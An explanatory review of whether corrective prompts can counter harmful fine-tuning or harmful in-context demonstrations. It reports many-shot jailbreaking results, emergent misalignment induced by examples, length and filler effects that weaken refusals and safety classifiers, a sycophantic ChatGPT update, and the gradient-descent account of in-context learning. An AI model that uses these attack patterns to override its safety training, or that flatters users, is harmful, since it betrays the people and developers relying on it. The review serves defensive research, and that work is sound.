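# Can prompting correct a language model as strongly as fine-tuning or harmful context can change it?

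## What are the two ways of correcting a model, and what would equal strength mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each *token* (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training has set, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The prompt is all the text the network is given before the answer begins. It consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the latest request, so it differs between conversations.

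Write θ for the weights, q for the latest request, c for everything else in the prompt, and a for an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(a | c, q; θ) = P(a₁ | c, q; θ) × P(a₂ | c, q, a₁; θ) × …

Changing a model's answer to a question q requires changing its parameters θ or its context c, unless one intervenes in the computation while it runs. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) call these the two primary ways of getting new information into a model in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*

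Suppose a company runs an assistant that should refuse to help with fraud. It should refuse to write a text message that pretends to be from a bank, but still explain how to recognise one. If the assistant starts writing the fake messages, the company can retrain it or add text to the prompt.

### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. The trainer takes a request with the answer that the model ought to give, computes a loss L, which is large when the model finds that answer improbable, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

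θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. The trainer typically repeats this over thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for a new task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3.

Safety training is the fine-tuning a developer uses to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. It usually has two stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and each update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After this training, the assistant in the example refuses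 the bank message even when nothing in the prompt mentions fraud.

The other route leaves θ unchanged. The prompt contains an instruction or a few worked examples, and the model carries on in the same way. Brown and colleagues called this *in-context learning*. Each worked example, a request with its answer, is a demonstration (or *shot*). If a prompt pairs English words with their French translations, the model will answer the next English word with a French one, without further training. Brown and colleagues could fit 10 to 100 demonstrations into GPT-3's context window (2,048 tokens), the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023 alone. A prompt can now hold hundreds of demonstrations or more.

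Demonstrations can teach conduct as well as translation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, set two kinds side by side. Both start from a harmful request. A harmful demonstration follows it with an answer that complies, and a corrective demonstration follows it with a refusal. If f is the model and (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) are corrective demonstrations, then a developer who places them ahead of every user request x has in effect built a new model g:

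g(x) = f([x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x])

The weights of f and g are identical, yet g may refuse where f complied.

Where the corrective text appears in the prompt also matters. Chat models mark each passage with a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person's messages, and *assistant* for the model's own replies. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that models learn in training to treat system text as authoritative and assistant text as a record of good behaviour, while user text may contain anything. Corrective text therefore starts with more authority in the system role than in a user's message.

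Two lines of work suggest, but do not establish, that prompting and fine-tuning are equally powerful. Enough harmful demonstrations in a prompt can override safety training, an attack that Anil and colleagues named many-shot jailbreaking. Some theorists also hold that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind fine-tuning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a prompt's effect as equivalent to a small temporary change of weights.

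### Two measures of behaviour

Most safety studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Someone puts a set of requests to the model, a judge marks each response 1 if it complies and 0 if it does not, and the rate is the average of the marks. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model. If the assistant writes 30 of 100 fake bank messages, its rate is 30%. (The name fits oddly where there is no attacker, as when a fine-tuned model complies with a plain request, but the arithmetic is the same.)

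Rates from different studies often can't be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are between rates that don't measure the same thing, because the studies differ in their requests, their judges or how they count. For example, a model that complies with a request 5% of the time on a single try will comply at least once in fifty tries about 92% of the time, so a study that samples once would report a much lower rate for the same model than a study that keeps the worst of fifty responses. Differences within one study, with the same requests and the same judge before and after a correction, are much safer to interpret.

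The second measure is the negative log-probability, −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer a researcher has written out. A lower value means the answer is more likely, so a correction should raise the value for a harmful answer. The probability of a long answer is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities, so researchers often average −log P over the tokens.

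Anil and colleagues used this measure because it detects changes reliably even when attacks very rarely succeed. For example, a corrective prompt might cut the probability of a harmful "yes" to a yes-or-no question from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. A hundred sampled answers would probably contain no "yes" before or after the correction, which would make the attack success rate 0% both times. But the negative log-probability of "yes" would rise from 6.9 to 11.5 (in natural logarithms).

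Measuring the probability of a particular harmful answer has two weaknesses. It is only a proxy for misbehaviour, because a model that gives that exact wording a low probability might still comply in other words. It can also mislead when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that a fine-tuned model and a prompted model differ in both their weights and their input, so a gap in raw probability need not mean that one has learned better. They instead test whether each model ranks correct text above incorrect text. For the fraud example, the equivalent test is whether the assistant is more likely to refuse than comply, and by how much. This can be expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of not refusing, which is zero when the two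 are equally likely.

### What a corrective prompt may have to overcome

The assistant might be writing fake bank messages for any of three reasons, and they make different demands on a correction.

Somebody may have filled the prompt with harmful demonstrations. The problem is then in the context c, and the weights are unchanged since safety training. If the company deletes the demonstrations, the model goes back to refusing. A corrective prompt competes with other text in the same window, but the weights support it, because the model's prior (the probability it gives to a way of behaving before it has read any demonstrations) still favours refusal.

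Later fine-tuning may instead have changed the weights, which can happen by accident. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, list several ways this happens. These include emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples behaves badly across many subjects, and a loss of resistance to attacks after fine-tuning on harmless data. They add context confusion, in which a model learns behaviour that is right in the training examples and carries it over to requests where it is wrong. For example, the company might fine-tune its assistant on honest marketing texts, including some that a real bank sent to its customers, and get an assistant that writes in a bank's name for anyone. In such cases there is nothing to delete from the prompt, and the corrective text has to work against the model's prior instead of with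 it.

The bad behaviour may also be a default left by the original training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. The company added an instruction to the model's prompt in its coding tool Codex to suppress it. With a default like this, unlike a fault accidentally introduced by later fine-tuning, there may be no earlier version of the model without the fault to go back to.

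### Four meanings of "equally strong"

There are at least four ways to interpret the claim that prompting can correct a model as strongly as fine-tuning or harmful context changed it. Each is testable, and one can be true when another is false.

Equal strength could mean that each demonstration has the same effect. Against a harmful context, one corrective demonstration would then move the model towards refusal as far as one harmful demonstration moves it away. Log-odds are the natural unit for this comparison, because equal effects can look unequal in percentages. A demonstration that multiplies the odds of refusal by ten raises a refusal rate of 50% to 91%, but raises a rate of 99% only to 99.9%. Anil and colleagues separate the size of the effect from the model's starting point by fitting a curve to the negative log-probability of a harmful answer as demonstrations accumulate. The curve's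 intercept reflects how likely the answer was without any demonstrations, and its exponent reflects how fast the model learns from them.

A fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning uses the same examples for both, as demonstrations in the prompt and as training data. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the mixed results of earlier comparisons partly to unequal numbers of examples, different model sizes and inadequate fine-tuning. Matching the amount of compute is harder, since fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, during training, while a long prompt takes a lot every time the model runs.

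A second meaning of equal strength is reaching the same final level of behaviour, which here is how rarely the assistant writes a fake bank message once further demonstrations stop helping or the context window is full. Weak demonstrations could still reach the same level as fine-tuning if enough of them fit, and strong ones could stop helping early. The attack success rate measures this level, but over-refusal must be measured too, because a correction that makes the assistant refuse harmless requests has gone too far. An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also turns away a customer who asks how to spot a fake message.

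Equal strength also depends on reach, which is how far a correction extends beyond its own examples. Corrective demonstrations about bank messages ought to stop other bank messages, but they may not stop a forged invoice or an email to a pensioner about a lottery prize. Ghosh and colleagues test on new material from the same source as the examples and from a different one. A fair comparison tests both routes on the same new requests. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) does this by scoring demonstrations and fine-tuning on the same 48 requests, which neither had used. Reach matters most where the damage has spread, as in emergent misalignment, because a correction confined to the subject of its demonstrations would leave most of the bad behaviour unchanged.

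Duration is the last of the four. A change to the weights applies in every conversation until someone changes them again. A prompt acts only while it is in the context window, so the developer has to supply it each time, pay to process it, and give up the space it occupies. Its influence may also fade as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page where the company publishes the instructions for its Claude apps, shows that besides the text at the start of every conversation, Anthropic may add a reminder to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions over long conversations.

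### Why the answer matters

Fine-tuning takes time and requires control of the weights. Wei and colleagues stress that corrective demonstrations require only the ability to send the model a conversation. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet can rewrite its prompt in seconds.

Developers who control the weights also use prompts as a quick repair. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter and agree with its users to a worrying degree. The company recognised the problem on a Sunday and changed the system prompt that night, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic reported a similar repair in its published assessment of Claude Fable 5. The model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and changes to the system prompt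 on Anthropic's website largely dealt with the problem. Such repairs cover only the product whose prompt the developer edits. Anthropic's system prompts, for instance, do not apply to customers who use Claude through its API, who have to write their own.

If prompting can match fine-tuning in all four senses, such a repair could be permanent. If it falls short in reach or final level, some of the bad behaviour stays in the product until the developer retrains or replaces the model. The same ease of access also lets users weaken the repair, since they write part of the prompt too. A company's corrective demonstrations may have to keep working even when a user pastes in hundreds of harmful ones after them.

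## How far can examples in a prompt move a safety-trained model?

A correction must be at least as large as the shift in behavior it has to undo. Models from 2023 that almost always refused harmful requests often complied after a few hundred harmful demonstrations in the prompt. Results on newer models vary much more, with some models barely changing and others starting to give dangerous advice on subjects the demonstrations didn't cover.

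### Many-shot jailbreaking in the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They put harmful demonstrations before a final request and recorded how often the model complied as they added demonstrations. On harmful requests, five demonstrations had essentially no effect, while 256 worked consistently. The table shows the share of requests the model answered, by subject.

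| Harmful demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates showed no sign of levelling off, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

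In log-odds, the deception column is a shift of about 6.5. With four demonstrations the model refused 99.6% of the requests, which puts the log-odds of refusal at about 5.5. With 205 it refused 27.3%, which puts them at about −1. The odds of refusal therefore fell by a factor of nearly 700, and a corrective prompt that fully cancelled the demonstrations would have to raise them by the same factor. (The factor is rough, because the 0.4% at the start comes from one or two answers out of several hundred.)

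Milder misbehaviour took fewer demonstrations. After about eight, Claude 2.0 responded to harmless questions with insults more than half the time, and after 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. Anil and colleagues also asked five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. After about 128 demonstrations, all five gave the malevolent answer almost every time. A one-word answer is presumably easier to change than a page of instructions.

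### The power law

Anil and colleagues also tracked the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Its average over many requests followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

E means the average. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so the curve starts at one demonstration, where its value is C + K. As demonstrations are added, the value falls toward a floor of K, at a rate set by the exponent α. If K is zero, enough demonstrations make the harmful answer almost certain.

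Suppose the company's assistant has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. After one demonstration, the probability of the fake bank message is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. The next table compares this assistant with two safer ones, one with a higher starting level and one with a smaller exponent.

| Harmful demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
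| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

The first assistant reaches 37% after 64 demonstrations. Doubling C raises the number of demonstrations needed to 256, while halving α raises it to 4,096. At 16 demonstrations these two safer assistants have the same rate, so a test at only that length would not show which one learns less from harmful examples. A positive K would protect better still, because it caps the probability. With K = 1, the cap is 37%.

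Among Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, the larger ones had larger exponents on many tasks, and so needed fewer demonstrations. Changing the layout of the demonstrations or adding more safety training shifted the starting level but hardly changed the exponent.

Power laws also described how well a model learned from demonstrations of trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer would find it hard to remove the weakness without damaging that useful ability.

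### Harmful demonstrations on newer models

Two papers from 2026 tested GPT-5.4 and reached very different results. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 12 harmful demonstrations. With text demonstrations, GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 10.8% with none to 29.2% with four and 46.9% with 12. Gemini 3.5's rose from 19.3% to 37.6% and then 50.5%. In log-odds, GPT-5.4 moved by about 2.0 and Gemini 3.5 by about 1.5, with roughly 60% of the change in each model coming from the first four demonstrations.

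Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the inputs, so demonstrations were not the only pressure on these models. With eight demonstrations, strengthening the text perturbation from weakest to strongest raised GPT-5.4's rate from 34.6% to 51.6%. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), by contrast, harmful demonstrations in a plain question-and-answer layout succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.4.

The zero compliance rate is probably the better guide to what a few plain demonstrations do to GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand hundreds. Claude 2.0 also complied with almost nothing after four demonstrations, and a model's rate after so few can be low because of its starting level alone. Measuring the exponent would require a series of longer prompts.

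### Carrying over to other subjects

In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues took the final request from the same collection as the demonstrations, but they also tried demonstrations on different subjects from the request. When the request called for deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone had no effect, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other subjects, the mismatch weakened the effect, though the effect still grew with the number of demonstrations.

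Zhang and colleagues also found that more varied demonstrations had a larger effect. With eight text demonstrations in each case, drawing them from eight categories of harm instead of one raised the rate from 26.2% to 41.9% in GPT-5.4, and from 27.5% to 43.7% in Gemini 3.5. If corrective demonstrations work the same way, they will also have to cover varied subjects.

All these final requests were harmful or invited a harmful answer. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether bad demonstrations also make models answer innocent questions badly. They gave 11 models 16 demonstrations of bad advice on a single subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports), then asked open-ended questions that did not touch on that subject. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers. A coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out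 of 100 for agreement with human values.

In a second experiment, the demonstrations contained false beliefs, such as the idea that the colour red angers bulls, but no harmful advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the nine models tested in both experiments.

| Model | After 16 examples of bad advice | After 16 false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
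| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the prompt contained no demonstrations, the judge marked only one answer as misaligned. With just two false beliefs in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro suggested gambling one's savings at a casino as a way to make money quickly. Its rate of misaligned answers rose as the number of demonstrations grew to 32. Larger models were not reliably less misaligned. In nine comparisons between models from the same family, the larger model had the higher rate in five and the lower rate in one. Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the rate either.

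In 67% of the cases that Afonin and colleagues examined, the reasoning behind a misaligned answer mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In some, the model identified the risk to the user but still followed the pattern of the demonstrations. So the demonstrations changed the model's behaviour without removing its ability to recognise harm, and a corrective prompt could still use that ability.

In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models, gave GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code and saw no broad misalignment. The choice of examples may explain this better than the choice of model, because Afonin and colleagues also saw no effect when they gave 64 examples of insecure code to four Gemini and Qwen models. They suspect that code is too unlike an open-ended question for the behaviour to carry over.

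How the prompt presents the examples also matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice about either finance or sports, drawing ten separate sets for each subject. When the advice appeared as demonstrations, the model gave misaligned answers 31% of the time for finance and 32% for sports. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rate was below 1%. The rates hardly changed on a stricter set of questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. Harmful text therefore had little effect on this model unless the model treated it as behaviour to continue.

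Several other models changed less or not at all. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the financial examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. The results for those three come from a screening test with only 32 answers per condition, which could have missed a true rate of several per cent. Still, they show that findings from a susceptible Gemini model don't apply to all current models.

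More examples did not always mean a larger effect. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate after financial advice fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples, so they could not separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effects of their content or the length of the prompt. Still, the decline suggests that the power law found for harmful requests in 2023 models may not hold for every kind of misbehaviour in later ones.

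### How much of the shift comes from length alone?

A prompt with hundreds of demonstrations is also very long, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of length. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose, a single example repeated many times, or meaningless filler, and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

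Harmless questions and answers weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones, and in the Llama models they weakened it more. Meaningless filler also weakened refusal in the Llama models at least as much as harmful examples did. When Kim and colleagues fit different numbers of examples into prompts of the same length, the number of examples mattered less than the length of the prompt. The attack's success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the limit of the context window, whereas ordinary in-context learning would suggest a steady rise.

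Most of the prompts in these experiments also contained an instruction that pushed the model towards misbehaviour. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models largely resisted, although misbehaviour rose near the maximum length. The main finding is therefore that long text weakens a model's resistance to a hostile instruction, which is a narrower claim than that long text makes a model harmful by itself.

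Training may have produced some of this pattern. Kim and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In that version, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as expected if the model was learning from the examples. The tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

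Length doesn't explain everything, though. In the mismatch experiment by Anil and colleagues, demonstrations about discrimination failed but a varied set succeeded, and nothing suggests that the varied prompts were much longer. When Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful answers, word for word, as documents, the effect almost vanished. So in Claude 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, much of the shift depended on what the examples were and how the model treated them.

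Kim and colleagues found no clear advantage from varied topics, unlike Anil and colleagues. They suggest the source of the examples may explain the difference, because they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model that lacked safety training. Harmful patterns that are new to a model may influence it more, though neither paper tested this directly.

Long text might also weaken safety by diluting the harmful part. *LongGuard* (2026) measures this in safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen text for unsafe content. The classifiers caught 76% of unsafe samples at about 250 tokens, but only 25% when harmless filler lengthened the text to 32,000 tokens. When the longer text repeated the unsafe content instead, they still caught about 67%. A chat model may have similar difficulty with one harmful request after 100,000 tokens of ordinary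 prose, although detecting unsafe content is a different task from refusing a request.

The effect of prompt length on refusal differs between models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the tasks of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. At the same lengths, some models refused more often and others less. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), 15 frontier models generally refused explicitly harmful requests, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered parts of the text, particularly in longer contexts.

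Corrective demonstrations can counteract harmful ones, but they also lengthen the prompt, which is a problem if length itself weakens refusal. In the Llama models Kim and colleagues tested, even harmless questions and answers weakened refusal. Corrective demonstrations might work better than harmless ones because they show the model refusing, but their content would have to outweigh the effect of the added length.

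## Does in-context learning work like gradient descent, and would that make it reversible?

Some researchers explain in-context learning as gradient descent that takes place inside a model while it reads its prompt. If they are right, hundreds of harmful demonstrations act like a short course of harmful fine-tuning. Even then, an equal number of corrective demonstrations generally would not cancel the harmful ones. The explanation is exact for some small, simplified networks, but the evidence that large language models work this way is much weaker.

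### One step of gradient descent

Linear regression is the simplest place to see a gradient step of the kind that fine-tuning takes. The learner gets N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and predicts Wx for any input x. The loss is half the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The sum runs over the examples, and Wxᵢ − yᵢ is the error on example i. (If each input is a list of numbers, W is a list too, and the formula keeps the same form.)

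Take two examples of doubling, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and start from W = 0. The errors are −2 and −4. With η = 0.2, one step changes W by −0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for a new input of 3 therefore rises from 0 to 3. Further steps would bring it closer to the right answer, 6.

### Proofs for simplified models

Language models are transformers, a type of network that uses *attention* layers to move information between tokens. In an attention layer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the latest token's query q with every key kᵢ by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products, which gives a match score written kᵢ · q. It then adds up the values vᵢ, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Before this sum, a standard layer passes the scores through a function called softmax, which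 makes them positive and add up to one. *Linear attention* leaves softmax out, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q).

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a gradient step can be written in the same form. Multiply the weight change ΔW by a new input x, and the change in the prediction is

ΔWx = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each example contributes its error, weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A linear attention layer therefore reproduces the step if its own weights produce the following:

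- the key for each example is its input, xᵢ;
- the value is its error under the starting weights, Wxᵢ − yᵢ;
- the query is the new input, x;
- the layer multiplies the total by −η/N. (The published construction flips the sign in a separate last step.)

In the doubling example, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are −2 and −4, and the query is 3. The match scores are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30. Multiplying by −0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as gradient descent. The layer's own weights haven't changed, and the updated W is only a way of describing what the layer computed.

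This layer computes every error at the starting W, so no example affects another's contribution. It also adds up the contributions, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. A stack of such layers can take several steps.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on a stream of random regression problems with ten examples each. A single trained layer predicted almost exactly what one gradient step would, and its weights matched the construction apart from rescalings that don't change the layer's output. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by showing that, for regression data of this kind, the weights that minimise a single linear attention layer's training loss make it take one gradient step from W = 0.

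Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved a different version, in which a transformer with softmax and the other standard parts can take a gradient step on a single example using a fixed number of layers. With n times as many layers, it can take n steps in a row. Each step then starts from a W that the earlier examples have changed, so the order of the examples can matter.

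The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained did something else, however. On regression problems without noise, their 16-layer model predicted much more like exact least squares, which finds the W with the lowest total squared error, than like one gradient step or one pass through the examples. Which method a model resembled most depended on its depth and on the noise in the data. So even in regression, gradient descent is only one of several methods that a transformer can learn. (Others describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the prompt updates a belief about the task.)

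### Measurements on language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to GPT-style language models. They dropped softmax and a scaling factor from the attention formula, then separated the demonstrations' part of the sum from the rest of the prompt's. The output becomes

(W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

W₀ is the matrix that the rest of the prompt produces alone. Each demonstration token adds the product of its value and its key (the ᵀ turns the key from a column into a row, so the product is a matrix). A gradient step on a linear layer also adds products of this kind, each an error times an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values *meta-gradients* and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

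This algebra shows that the two sums have the same form, but not that the values in a real model are errors. In the regression construction, von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make every value an error. In a trained language model the values could be anything, so ΔW need not reduce any recognisable training loss. Showing that in-context learning works like gradient descent in real models therefore requires measurements.

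Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared putting up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same demonstrations, in the same order, for one pass. The fine-tuning changed only the weights that produce keys and values. In-context learning also gave the right answer in 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

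Part of this overlap comes from in-context learning being more accurate than fine-tuning. A method that gets nearly every answer right will also get right most of the answers that another method does, even if the two work differently. On one set of film reviews, in-context learning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 73.9%.

Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the output of the attention layers. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with about 0 for random changes.

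*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in that measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a standard length before subtracting the original output from each, so part of the original stays in both differences and makes them look alike. Two unrelated random changes, if large enough, can score 0.25 on this measure, more than either model scored.

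Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling and added a stricter baseline, a transformer with random weights, which can't learn in context. Across five of the tasks, similarity scores for attention outputs averaged 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. On a second measure, which compares changes in how much attention each token receives, the trained model scored somewhat higher, 0.22 against 0.15. Any similarity seems to come largely from the network's structure rather than from a learning method the model acquired in training.

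They also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on all the later layers, because it is calculated from the error at the model's final output. Deutch and colleagues tried a modified gradient descent in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. It resembled in-context learning more closely on three of four measures, so a looser form of the gradient account could still be right, but the corrected scores were still low, at 0.17 for attention outputs and 0.34 for the second measure.

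Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to extending the results on regression to language models, because the proofs show only that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, not that the weights of real language models do.

The models in the regression experiments trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text and pick up in-context learning in the process. At the size of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, the construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also uses the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples, but a model's weights stay the same however many examples the prompt contains.

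Their most direct objection is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch does not, because it adds up all the gradients before changing the model. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations of sorting news articles by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. They varied more than after batch gradient descent, as expected, but also more than after stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two training methods that do depend on order. This counts outright against the batch version of the comparison and suggests that the step-by-step version leaves out part of what makes order matter in a real model.

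Shen and colleagues then compared the models' predictions. The ten most likely next tokens stayed fairly similar when the demonstrations were reordered, but were quite different after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, found that attention outputs in newer models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, also differed between prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. The outputs were most alike near the first and last layers and differed in the middle ones, where Mishra and colleagues expect the model to process the demonstrations as a whole.

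A model's weights can hold what a prompt teaches, but ordinary fine-tuning on only a few answers apparently fails to put it there. With four examples of film reviews, a Qwen3 model reached 85% accuracy by prompting and 65% by fine-tuning. When Mishra and colleagues first trained the weights to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs and then fine-tuned as usual, accuracy reached 90%.

Both groups fine-tuned until the model stopped improving, whereas the theory describes one or a few small gradient steps. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that in-context learning works like ordinary fine-tuning than against the claim that it works like a single gradient step.

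### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

Researchers argued for a related, more general claim in 2025 and 2026. Dherin and colleagues prove that a prompt has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the model's weights. Their proof doesn't assume linear attention or a special kind of prompt.

Their proof concerns the part of a transformer that comes after each attention layer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes one token at a time. It begins by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the latest token when the prompt contains no demonstrations, and a + δ the output when it does. Now leave the demonstrations out and add this to W instead:

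ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is a · a, the squared length of a. Multiplying the changed matrix by a gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

This is what the original matrix gives with the demonstrations present, so the rest of the MLP's computation is the same too. Dherin and colleagues call the change *implicit* because the model never computes it. The update is one column of numbers multiplied by one row (a *rank-1* matrix), and it leaves W's effect unchanged for any input at right angles to a. In a full transformer, some of the attention output bypasses the MLP, so an exact match also requires changing a list of numbers that the block adds at the end.

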